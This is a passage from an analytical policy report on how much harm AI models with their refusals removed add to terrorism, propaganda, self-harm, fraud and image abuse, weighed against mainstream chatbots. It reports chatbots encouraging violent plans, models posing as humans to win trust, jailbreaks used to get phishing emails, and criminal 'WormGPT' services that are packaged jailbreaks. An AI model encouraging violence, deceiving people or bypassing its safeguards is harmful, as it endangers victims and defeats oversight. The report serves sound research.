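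Only two of the 27 models were altered versions, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of removing refusals. If every model received the same number of prompts, those two produced about 7% of the responses. Even if all of their responses were useful to an attacker, more than a quarter of the other models' responses must have been useful too. A would-be attacker can therefore use ordinary chatbots as well as search engines, and altered models add less harm than one would infer from comparing them with search engines alone.

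The effect of removing refusals also depends on the weapon. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a press release about the same test, reports that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or obtaining firearms. Removal can only add answers to requests that models would have refused, so it could add more about explosives than about knives or guns. If Glazzard and his colleagues are right that attackers prefer simple weapons, removal makes the least difference to the most common kinds of attack.

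The test left out follow-up questions, which are one of the main differences between a model and a search engine. A model can fit its advice to the user's situation and help again when something goes wrong. This could keep an inexperienced attacker from giving up, but it could also mislead the attacker, since a beginner may not notice a mistake. The testers graded text and did not study people, so their results don't show whether someone with a model would plan better than someone with a search engine.

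A model can also keep the user company. This may matter more than any fact it supplies.

### The danger of cheerful agreement

Samuel Hunter, who co-leads NCITE's work on AI, worries more about encouragement than about information. Developers train models to be friendly, and removing the refusals leaves that friendliness in place. The modified model may respond enthusiastically to a violent plan when the original would have objected. Hunter calls this a "bubbly persona" in the NPR story that Michigan Public republished. If the user has no other social connection, the model's approval may be the only reaction the plan receives.

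At NCITE's second demonstration, on 1 September 2026, a congressional staffer got a model to describe a terrorist attack and then asked whether to carry it out. The model said yes. This is one exchange, and the earlier request may have made that answer more likely. Still, it illustrates the danger of encouragement, which a count of instructions would miss. *Guardrails Under Test* similarly argues that a model could ease someone's doubts over a long conversation without ever explaining how to make a weapon.

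Glazzard and his colleagues are sceptical that chatbots can radicalise people. They describe becoming a terrorist as a social process that varies from person to person, and cite research showing that people filter messages through their existing beliefs and relationships. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn a typical user into a terrorist, but a weaker reply to Hunter, who worries about an isolated person already drawn to violence. Much of the research they cite also concerns media messages sent to many people, while a chatbot adapts its messages to the person using it.

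Their article mentions Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. The case shows that someone planning an attack may confide in a companion chatbot, but it doesn't show whether he would have gone to the castle without it.

Researchers can measure encouragement separately from refusal. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports on tests of mainstream chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In those tests, Anthropic's Claude refused to help in 68% of its responses and actively discouraged violence in 76% of tests. Taking the same two measurements of an open-weight model before and after removing its refusals would test Hunter's concern directly.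 NCITE's accounts of its demonstrations contain no such figures.

### Attacks involving mainstream chatbots

In May 2025 a 16-year-old carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the attacker used generative AI to prepare the attack and draft a manifesto. SOFX, citing Finnish court records, reports that the tool was ChatGPT. GNET lists several attacks of this kind and cautions that AI's effect on each is hard to determine.

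One issue in the dispute over a deadly shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is whether ChatGPT did more than supply facts to the suspected gunman, who allegedly discussed his plans with it beforehand. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes one of several lawsuits, and Florida's attorney general is also suing (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *AI Report*, 2026). OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In response to a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, it also argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

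Another group of lawsuits centers on the conversations a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had with ChatGPT before her attack. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Court filings quote her chats. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) includes a quoted reply in which the chatbot tells her, "You can still be twisted", and advises her to be clever about it. The filings also allege that OpenAI did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings (McQue, 2026, *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*).

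These quotations come from people suing the company, who have reason to choose the most damaging ones. A fuller record exists, but OpenAI refused to give the shooter's chat history to the provincial government, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

In all three cases the attacker or suspect used a hosted service with its refusals in place. Either the refusals failed or the questions never triggered them. The cases show that a chatbot can give some kinds of help and encouragement before an attack without being altered, but they cannot show what removing refusals would add.

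British Columbia's government argues that a single call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI could have made that call because it could see the shooter's chats. If the shooter had used an altered model on a private computer, no company could have seen the chats and alerted the police. Losing this chance to intervene could be a serious added harm, but its size depends on how often companies notice a real plan and act on it.

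### No prosecution that names an altered model

None of these court cases names a model whose refusals had been removed. Prosecutors in Israel charged a 16-year-old over an attempted attack in 2025 after he consulted ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database. In June 2025, a suspect arrested for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks in New York said he had "used AI" to help make it, but GNET's account doesn't identify the AI. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that an altered model is close to an ideal tool for terrorists, but it cites no prosecution involving one.

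Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, extremism or mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though this does not mean that AI caused the deaths. The cases involved at least 11 tools, which neither the article nor the press release lists, so an altered model could be among them.

The lack of a known prosecution is only weak evidence that attackers do not use altered models. Court cases lag behind the recent growth in the supply of these models, and police and lawyers can more easily link a crime to a mainstream chatbot because its operator keeps records they can demand.

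### Propaganda and hate

The only detailed test of hateful output concerns HitlerGPT, a chatbot that imitates Adolf Hitler. Lin and colleagues found it among the GitHub projects in their survey and gave it 192 prompts about Hitler and racist hatred. They used the same phrase search and scoring as in their larger comparison.

| Model | Prompts answered | Harmfulness score from GPT-4o, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
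| HitlerGPT | 94.27% (181) | 3.86 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 3.65% (7) | 1.07 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 4.17% (8) | 1.30 |

HitlerGPT is a chatbot made by further training Pythia-410M, a small research model, on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. Pythia never had refusal training, so HitlerGPT's maker had no refusals to remove. Lin and colleagues did not test Pythia without the extra training, so it is unclear how much of the hateful output came from Hitler's texts and how much from the lack of refusals.

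The model is also very small by current standards, with 410 million parameters. Its phrase-search result may include rambling answers, although the high harmfulness score suggests that many were hateful. Neither measure shows whether the text would persuade anyone. A larger model might write more convincingly, but the test does not show this.

Some analysts expect propaganda to be one of the main uses of AI in terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the falling cost of persuasive material as a reason. It predicts that AI's overall effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, as extremists use widely available tools opportunistically. The analysts Broekaert and Clarke note that extremists recruited through social media for years before companies built moderation teams, so a new technology can help them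 considerably.

Glazzard and his colleagues doubt that more text will bring many more recruits. They argue that competition for readers' attention has grown because everyone can now produce more content. Supporters may also distrust machine-written material, especially in jihadist movements that value recognised religious authority. Machine-written text would be more useful to a group that already has an audience or needs translations.

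Removing refusals may help propagandists little, because they have other options. Glazzard and his colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers obtained material useful to terrorists almost as often by asking plainly as by using jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues found 238 uncensored models whose descriptions mention hateful or insulting speech, about 2% of their total, but a general model could write the same material.

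### Threats against a named person

A badly written threat can still frighten someone. Often the alarming part is a home address or a child's name, which the sender already has. Anyone can write such a message without AI, so AI probably adds little to the harm from a single threat.

Models without refusals could make more difference to a campaign of threats, by producing hundreds of distinct messages, writing in a language the sender doesn't know, or disguising the sender's style. These uses are plausible, but the tests of uncensored models do not measure them. Lin and colleagues' larger comparison put hate, insults and violence in one category, so it gives no separate rate for threats. The congressman's question about kidnapping a colleague tested whether a model would give practical help in finding a victim, which is a different danger from writing threats.

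### Encouragement of self-harm

With self-harm, the person at risk is usually the user, who may have chosen the model for a harmless reason. Someone might install an uncensored model for adult fiction and turn to it months later during a crisis. The original model might have declined to discuss methods and suggested where to find help. The altered one might go along with whatever the user proposed, and nobody else would see the conversation.

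This risk is plausible, but the available evidence again concerns mainstream services. Michigan Public reports that some parents have accused AI chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

Lin and colleagues found 237 uncensored models whose descriptions mention self-harm or mental health. Some may be intended for emotional support and others for role-play about self-harm, so the figure is not a count of models that encourage self-harm. It also doesn't show how many people use these models in a crisis. Refusals can do harm too, because a person who wants to describe painful thoughts may feel rejected if a model abruptly declines to talk.

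### Violent fiction

A violent story about invented people harms nobody directly, and many people write and read such stories without hurting anyone. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a lawsuit alleging that the chatbot wrote violent stories for the shooter before the attack. The stories may have been a rehearsal, a warning of what she intended, or just something she liked to read.

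Requests for violent stories alone would be a poor way to identify attackers. If a million people asked a chatbot for such stories and ten of them later attacked someone, a company that reported everyone who asked would send the police 100,000 names for each attacker. It could do better by checking each user's other conversations for real names, places and dates.

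## Fraud and deception

Removing a model's refusals probably adds less to fraud than the compliance rates suggest, because most of the writing in a scam looks harmless. A fraudster can ask an ordinary chatbot to translate a friendly message or tidy up a business letter without mentioning the scam. Most evidence about real scams also concerns ordinary commercial models, especially ChatGPT.

### What a model adds at each step

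In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks, then steers them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and kept the conversations going. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

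Scammers look for people who have money and are open to persuasion. Workers in these scam operations asked about a target's job, family and investment experience in the first few chats, and dropped anyone who seemed poor or sceptical. A criminal who wants a company's passwords can instead start from public information, which a model can summarise quickly. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* that an automated tool built accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases. Refusals are unlikely to prevent this profiling, because a recruiter or conference organiser might want the same summary of somebody's work.

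A scam's first message may be a text to a "wrong number" or an email that seems to come from a colleague. A model can write many variations of it and translate them into languages the scammer doesn't speak. Some models refuse when a user openly asks for a scam. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, gave six leading models 40 requests each, some plain and some jailbreaks, for messages that would deceive older people. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 helped least. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four types of request.

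One email in Heiding and Lermen's study, written by a Meta model, offered the reader free coffee at a charity event. The researchers had told the model that the aim was to cheat people out of money, and it still complied. A real charity could send the same text, and only the false sender and the link made the email fraudulent. Heiding and Lermen point out that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form, so nobody can reliably tell them apart by their content. A fraudster who didn't reveal the purpose could probably get such an email from a stricter model too.

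Most of the work is the long conversation that follows. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they pasted a victim's messages into ChatGPT and asked it to draft a reply, translate one, or make one sound like it came from a wealthy professional. The messages may contain only affection and small talk for weeks, and developers have no reason to make a model refuse to write those.

The same researchers tested whether content filters could detect these conversations. They had GPT-4.1, a model with refusals, write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues and ran filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google on them. For comparison, they tested dialogues from blunter scams. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of the dialogues from tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, and 75.6% of those from scams about overpayments in online shopping. None of the three filters correctly identified any of the romance-baiting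 dialogues. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of them, but for irrelevant reasons, such as classifying a teasing compliment as harassment.

The dialogues were synthetic, although experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them for realism. Filters are separate from refusals, but both respond to the content of the text, so refusals would probably also hinder an overt fraud more than one that develops gradually.

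Payment is the step scammers are least willing to leave to a model. Workers said senior staff handled it because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. A model can still supply supporting documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, whose members used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share purchases. The members told victims to pay activation fees and fictitious fines. Refusals are more likely to work at this stage, because a request for a forged passport is hard to mistake for ordinary business, but they evidently did not stop this network from getting at least some of its forgeries.

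Lin and colleagues found a large gap in compliance for fraud using openly harmful prompts. A scammer who divides the work into ordinary-looking tasks has little need for a model without refusals. Removing refusals would help more with openly threatening scripts, such as a message from a fake police officer. It could also help with fully automated scams, in which a single refusal mid-conversation might alert the victim.

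### Criminal chatbots sold by subscription

WormGPT, the best-known chatbot made for criminals, went on sale in 2023. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, it ran on an open model from EleutherAI that had never been trained to refuse requests, so there were no refusals to remove. The service closed later that year, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its maker.

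WormGPT attracted buyers, but their payments don't show that anyone used it. *Malla*, a study of criminal AI services (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), traced $28,325 in payments made to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two rivals, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, and never received access to any of them. Other WormGPT buyers reported the same problem on criminal forums.

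Cisco's security research group, Talos, tried to buy FraudGPT. The seller supplied a login that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for software to get past the login page. The researchers concluded that the seller had no working product and was cheating other criminals. Advertised features are therefore poor evidence of what a criminal chatbot can do, or even that it exists.

Lin, Liao and colleagues examined 212 malicious services and projects from 2023. Only 14 were products sold on underground markets. The other 198 were free public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where users can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model. Of these, 197 used jailbreaks, and four of the five models behind them were commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. In tests, 184 of the 198 could produce malicious code, but only 80 could write a readable phishing email. The malicious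 chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, although some users may only have been curious.

The researchers labelled five of the 14 products "uncensored", but not all five used open-weight models. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT ran on older OpenAI models through OpenAI's API. When OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, both products stopped working, as did a third called DarkGPT. FreedomGPT, which was still running in March 2024, had the clearest link to an uncensored open-weight model. Its documentation led to a version of Meta's Llama 2 advertised as uncensored. Products built on downloaded models should last longer, since no company can retire those models.

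Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original closed. The Record reports that the security company Cato Networks examined two later versions from a criminal forum. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on Grok, which xAI hosts. The sellers had written instructions that bypassed these models' limits, so the products were packaged jailbreaks rather than new models. Subscriptions to such chatbots typically cost €60 to €100 a month.

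*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review for the security company Trend Micro, found that by the end of 2025 the criminal market depended mainly on jailbroken commercial services. It found no home-grown models running on criminals' own equipment. One service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for what its operator called an uncensored model on local hardware, but their analysis suggests that it secretly passed customers' requests to mainstream models from companies such as Google. Ciancaglini and Sancho acknowledge that anyone can download an uncensored model, but they consider those models less powerful than the one behind Xanthorox.

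Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a similar market in June 2026. By then, products called WormGPT and FraudGPT were mostly thin layers over commercial models, although some other sellers used adapted open-weight ones. Criminals also bought and sold stolen accounts on mainstream AI services. A stolen account gives a fraudster a better model than most of these products do, and if the company detects abuse, it will trace it to somebody else.

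Trend Micro, Rapid7, Cisco and Cato Networks all sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that the security industry has an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Their study, led from the University of Cambridge, covers 97,895 discussions mentioning AI on criminal forums from November 2022 to December 2025. They read more than 3,000 closely.

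The academics found little sign that criminal chatbots had proved useful. Most posts about them asked for free access or speculated about the future. Interest declined from early 2024 as users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. The apparent developers of one widely publicised chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could do as well or better with a jailbreak. The academics and the security companies therefore agree that the market depends mostly on other people's models. The companies' agreement carries some weight because warning of powerful new criminal models would probably have helped their sales more.

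### Trials of AI-written phishing

Several research teams have sent AI-written phishing emails to volunteers or employees and counted how many clicked a link. Someone who clicks may still notice the deception before typing a password or sending money.

In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, 101 people received one of four kinds of email. The results first appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), so the models used are now about two years old. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. The table shows the share of people who clicked.

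| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (written by a person), 3.7% (written by GPT-4o) |
| Personalised by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |

In the smaller trial, AI matched human experts. But if the four groups were of similar size, each had only about 25 people, so one extra click would raise a group's rate by four percentage points. The difference between 12% and 54% is also better evidence of the effect of personalisation than of AI, since emails personalised by people did equally well.

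Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid hosted services. They gave the model that wrote the emails extra training on invented phishing examples to improve the emails' structure, but this may also have weakened the model's refusals. GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the generic email, so its refusals did not stop the researchers.

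Their headline result, that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, probably overstates its effect, because the researchers could personalise emails only for people with information online and most people who received generic emails had none. Among people who did have information online, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the group and the email. Only 6.3% of people with the longest profiles clicked on personalised emails, compared with about 12% of those with short or medium profiles. With more material, the model paraphrased more and its emails drifted from the known facts.

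The main advantage of AI was its low cost. Each personalised email cost about three cents, and about one in ten led to a click, so a click cost roughly 30 cents. The researcher who personalised emails by hand got 24 clicks from nearly 12 hours of work, or about one every half hour. A model that still has its refusals offers the same saving if it writes the emails.

The employees knew that a phishing exercise was coming and had been told not to click on suspicious links, so an unexpected attack might fool more people. However, the university let the emails past its spam filter. This may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

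Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The researchers used jailbreaks to get the emails from models by Meta, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, all of which still had their refusals. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

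Nobody in this trial received emails written by a person, so the 11% doesn't show that AI is especially good at deceiving older people. The samples for individual models are also too small to rank them. Meta's models produced eight of the 12 successful emails, while none of the 33 written by OpenAI's models succeeded. But if every email had the same chance of success, about 4.5%, all 33 would still fail about one time in five.

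Ratings of emails are weaker evidence than clicks, because people asked to judge an email are already looking for signs of deception, but they agree with the click results. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails 4.17 for realism on average, compared with 3.77 for another set of emails. Participants were less suspicious of AI-written emails that seemed more personal.

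None of these trials compared the same model with and without its refusals. They measure how much AI helps a fraudster. An altered model would add that much help only if no other model would assist, and models with refusals wrote many of the successful emails, so it must add less.

### A model against human operators

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build the trust that romance-baiting scams depend on. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about online relationships and would involve chatting with two people for a week, but one of the two was a model. All the conversations were platonic and text-only, and 22 volunteers completed the week.

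The researchers mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o as a backup and to write summaries. Both models still had their refusals. They added software that made the model's texting habits seem human and told it not to reveal that it was an AI. In a separate test, the researchers gave similar instructions to Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them 300 times in total whether they were AI. None of the replies confirmed it.

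On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of volunteers, or about ten people, and the human partners persuaded 18%, or about four. Volunteers also reported trusting the model more, and one found its company "almost addictive". They sent the model at least 70% of their messages.

The model competed against university recruits who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal working duties. Professional scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. The human partner recommended a puzzle game and the model recommended a productivity tool, and some volunteers may simply have preferred one app to the other. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings.

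After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since nearly all the volunteers who voiced doubts during the week had decided that their partner was human. Some may have stayed suspicious and kept quiet out of politeness.

The trial shows that a commercial model with its refusals intact can keep up a false identity for a week and persuade some people to comply with its requests. No part of the conversation required a model with its refusals removed. The trial is too small to establish that models are better than people at winning trust.

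### Which models scammers use

The most direct evidence comes from people who worked in the scam operations. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked them about AI, and all 34 interviewees said they used ChatGPT every day. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Cost was the main obstacle to replacing workers with models, since forced labour was still cheaper.

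These workers came from one region, and the researchers found them largely through charities and survivor networks. Other kinds of fraudster may choose differently. But the accounts do not depend on an AI company's records, and they describe daily practice rather than advertisements.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) described scam networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and conversations with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some requests into ChatGPT and also ran an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI called unusual. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), other accounts that OpenAI banned belonged to people posing as law firms and US officials.

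The network in Poipet is the most recent of these cases. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have contacted hundreds of people. Some of the messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but the company could not verify this.

OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service, so its reports are about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind malicious operations may use different models at different stages. A scammer could translate greetings with ChatGPT and write threats with an uncensored model, and OpenAI would see only the greetings.

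OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The true ratio is probably lower, because a scammer who asks for a translation looks like any other user, whereas someone who asks whether a message is a scam is easy to count.

Criminal forums provide evidence from outside the companies. Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 2026 and found that many forum users had started using Claude for ordinary programming. Jailbreaking mainstream models had become harder and the methods more elaborate. Some users shared ways to bypass the refusals of open-weight models run on their own computers, but these models were generally slower and much less useful. Talos also identifies hardware as a limit on uncensored models. Open-weight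 models have improved since some of these posts were written, so this disadvantage may be shrinking.

The forum study also contains the best evidence that refusals hinder criminals. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale. But much of their evidence concerns hacking and malicious code, which are harder to disguise as ordinary requests than a love letter is. They also say they can learn little from their data about professional fraud against companies and consumers, which seems to take place elsewhere.

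Their material on romance scams suggests that making text easier to produce may not bring a matching increase in successful fraud. Forum users complained that people had become more wary of automated messages and that some potential victims were turning to chatbots for romance. A few advised charging more for contact with a real person. These are the impressions of anonymous sellers, but they fit the economics, since each charming message is worth less when every scammer can send a thousand.

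For a fraudster, the main attraction of a private model may be that no company can close the account. OpenAI found the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp, then banned its accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. If the network had run its own model, OpenAI would have had no accounts to ban, although WhatsApp could still have acted against the accounts that sent the messages. This protection comes from running an open-weight model privately, so a fraudster who used the model for translation and small talk would have it even if the model's refusals were intact.

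## How the harm differs between practical text, fiction and images

A scam letter does harm only if someone believes it, and attack instructions only if someone follows them. A story about invented people has no direct victim, so any harm must come through its effect on a reader. A fake nude of a real person can harm that person as soon as someone makes it, and again each time someone shares it. These differences affect who can intervene, how much removing a model's refusals adds to the harm, and what the law can prohibit.

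### Five cases compared

In the table, the characters in the first two cases are invented and the classmate is real. The last column covers a plain request to a model with working refusals.

| Case | Who suffers | When | Does copying add injury? | Who could detect it | Would refusals have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic story about adults | Nobody directly; perhaps a user who comes to depend on such stories | Gradually, if at all | No | A hosted service | Sometimes, but there is little injury to prevent |
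| Role-play with a child character | Nobody directly; a real child if it leads the user to offend | At the later offence, if there is one | Only if it influences more readers | A hosted service, or police who search the computer | Often |
| Scam message | The person it deceives | When they pay or give up a password | Yes, each copy may reach a new victim | The recipient, a bank, an email provider or a hosted service | Only if the request reveals the fraud |
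| Attack instructions | The people attacked | At the attack | Only if a copy reaches another willing attacker | A hosted service, or police after a tip | Sometimes; more often for explosives than for knives |
| Fake nude of a classmate | The classmate | When someone makes it, and each time someone shares it | Yes, to the same person | Other pupils, the school or a social network | Rarely, because most image tools have no refusals |

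Practical text causes injury only after somebody acts on it, which gives other people a chance to intervene. The retired doctor in Heiding and Lermen's phishing trial had earlier been targeted by a real scam, and he kept his money because his bank declined the payment. A fake nude harms the person it depicts as soon as others see it, so once a pupil has posted one to a class group chat, the school can only limit how far it spreads.

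It is harder to say whether the picture injures a classmate who never learns of it. One view is that making it without her consent wrongs her regardless, a moral claim that no survey could confirm or refute. A more practical answer is that the picture puts her at risk as soon as it exists, because its maker may share or lose it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that these tools turn what might have stayed a private fantasy into something others can see and pass on.

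People who discover fake nudes of themselves describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, even when the picture is wholly synthetic. In a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, 84% of teenagers and young adults said that fake nudes harm the people they depict. The survey measured opinions about harm rather than the harm itself.

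Sending more copies of a fraudulent letter also creates more victims, whereas sharing more copies of a fake nude harms the same person further. If a fraudster sends a letter to 1,000 people and 2% fall for it, 20 people each suffer a loss. If 1,000 people receive a fake nude, the person it depicts suffers, and she can't know which of the people she meets have seen it. Deleting one copy of the letter may save a recipient, but she would still have 999 copies of the picture to worry about if one were deleted.

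Images of known abuse are the easiest of these outputs to detect automatically. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a scan that border officers can run on a traveller's phone. In about 15 seconds, it compares the phone's files with a police database of millions of known abuse images. The scan finds only images already in the database, so it would miss a newly generated picture or a saved role-play. On a private computer, new images and new text are therefore about equally hard to find. An image becomes easier to find once it circulates and someone adds it to a database.

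The type of output is a guide to the likely harm, but what people do with it can matter more. A fake nude becomes a practical tool when someone uses it for blackmail. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion of children, in which 11% of the reports with identifiable tactics involved threats with fabricated sexual images. When someone sends a classmate a sexual story that names her, the story does much the same harm as a fake nude.

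### Subtracting what other tools could do

Suppose criminals use models without refusals to write 1,000 scam letters, and 20 people lose money. Suppose also that without those models, the criminals would have written only 900 letters, equally convincing, with jailbroken chatbots or by hand. At the same success rate, 18 people would still have lost money, so the added harm is two more victims. If the 900 letters had been less convincing, fewer than 18 people would have lost money, and the added harm would be greater.

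Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues wrote an influential early statement of this idea for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They called it marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They concluded that research at the time was not enough to measure it for several kinds of misuse.

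The evidence is best for scam messages. The ceiling of about 54 in 100 from the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the scam workers' daily use of ChatGPT and the phishing trials all suggest that removing refusals accounts for a small part of the harm from AI-written scams. None measures money lost, so the size of that part is unknown.

The data on attack instructions cover the text models produce, not attacks. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, models with their refusals intact often helped but refused most requests about explosives, so removing refusals could matter most there. An average is also a poor measure of a danger this rare and severe. If altered models made no difference to 999 would-be attackers but enabled one bombing, the average effect would look tiny even though the added harm was terrible.

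Erotic stories about invented adults probably add almost no harm when a model's refusals are removed, though this judgement rests on reasoning, not measurement. Such stories do little direct harm, and people can already get them from permissive services or human authors. A user who becomes dependent on an altered model might have become just as dependent on a commercial companion app.

Role-play with child characters is the hardest case to judge, because researchers have not established whether such fiction leads users to offend, and nobody knows how many users would have found similar role-play elsewhere. The added harm could be serious if the role-play makes offending more likely and many users have no other source. It could also reduce harm overall, if it diverts more people from offending than it encourages. The available data don't rule out either result, though most people would find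 the role-play unacceptable in both cases.

Pupils could make nearly all the same fake nudes without altered language models, because nudification tools work whether or not a language model refuses. Many of the pictures probably wouldn't exist without the nudification tools, since few pupils could produce a convincing fake by hand. The low price of nudification websites compared with commissioned deepfakes supports this, although it doesn't show how many pupils would otherwise have gone without a fake.

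### Replies to the idea of added harm

Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide the combined effect of many releases. A developer will usually find only a small difference, because earlier releases have already raised the baseline. If each of ten releases increased successful fraud by 3%, each increase would look minor, but together they would increase it by about 34%. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b posed no substantially greater danger than existing models is open to this objection.

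This is the strongest objection to the idea, but it applies to the choice of baseline, not to subtraction itself. Removing all models without refusals from the baseline at once, as in the example of the 20 victims, avoids counting one altered model as a harmless substitute for another. It also makes the comparison more hypothetical, because nobody can observe a world without these models, and no policy could quickly create one when copies are already in circulation.

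Another problem is that added harm depends on what other tools are available. For scams, it is small partly because criminals can use ordinary chatbots. If hosted services became better at detecting fraud, more criminals would turn to altered models, and the added harm from those models would rise even though the models hadn't changed. A chatbot company and a publisher of altered models could each correctly say that its own product adds little harm because criminals could use the other's, even though victims would still lose money.

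Subtracting the harm that people could have done with other tools also ignores how much effort those tools take. A bored teenager may give up at the first refusal, so an estimate that assumes everyone would have found another tool will be too low for impulsive users. It will be more accurate for professional criminals such as fraudsters, who lose income if they stop and may learn a jailbreak instead.

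Added harm is useful for judging what restricting altered models would achieve, but not for assigning blame. The 18 victims who would have lost money anyway were harmed as much as the other two, and the people who defrauded them are just as guilty. A court sentencing a fraudster or a charity helping the victims needs to consider the total harm.

### Real and invented children in US law

US law treats sexual images of children differently depending on whether the child is real, for reasons close to those in the five-case table. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that states could ban sexual images of real children even if the images are not obscene. The opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reviews that ruling. Two of the Court's reasons were that the images permanently record a child's abuse and that circulating them makes the harm worse. In *Osborne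 v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also allowed states to punish people for keeping such images at home.

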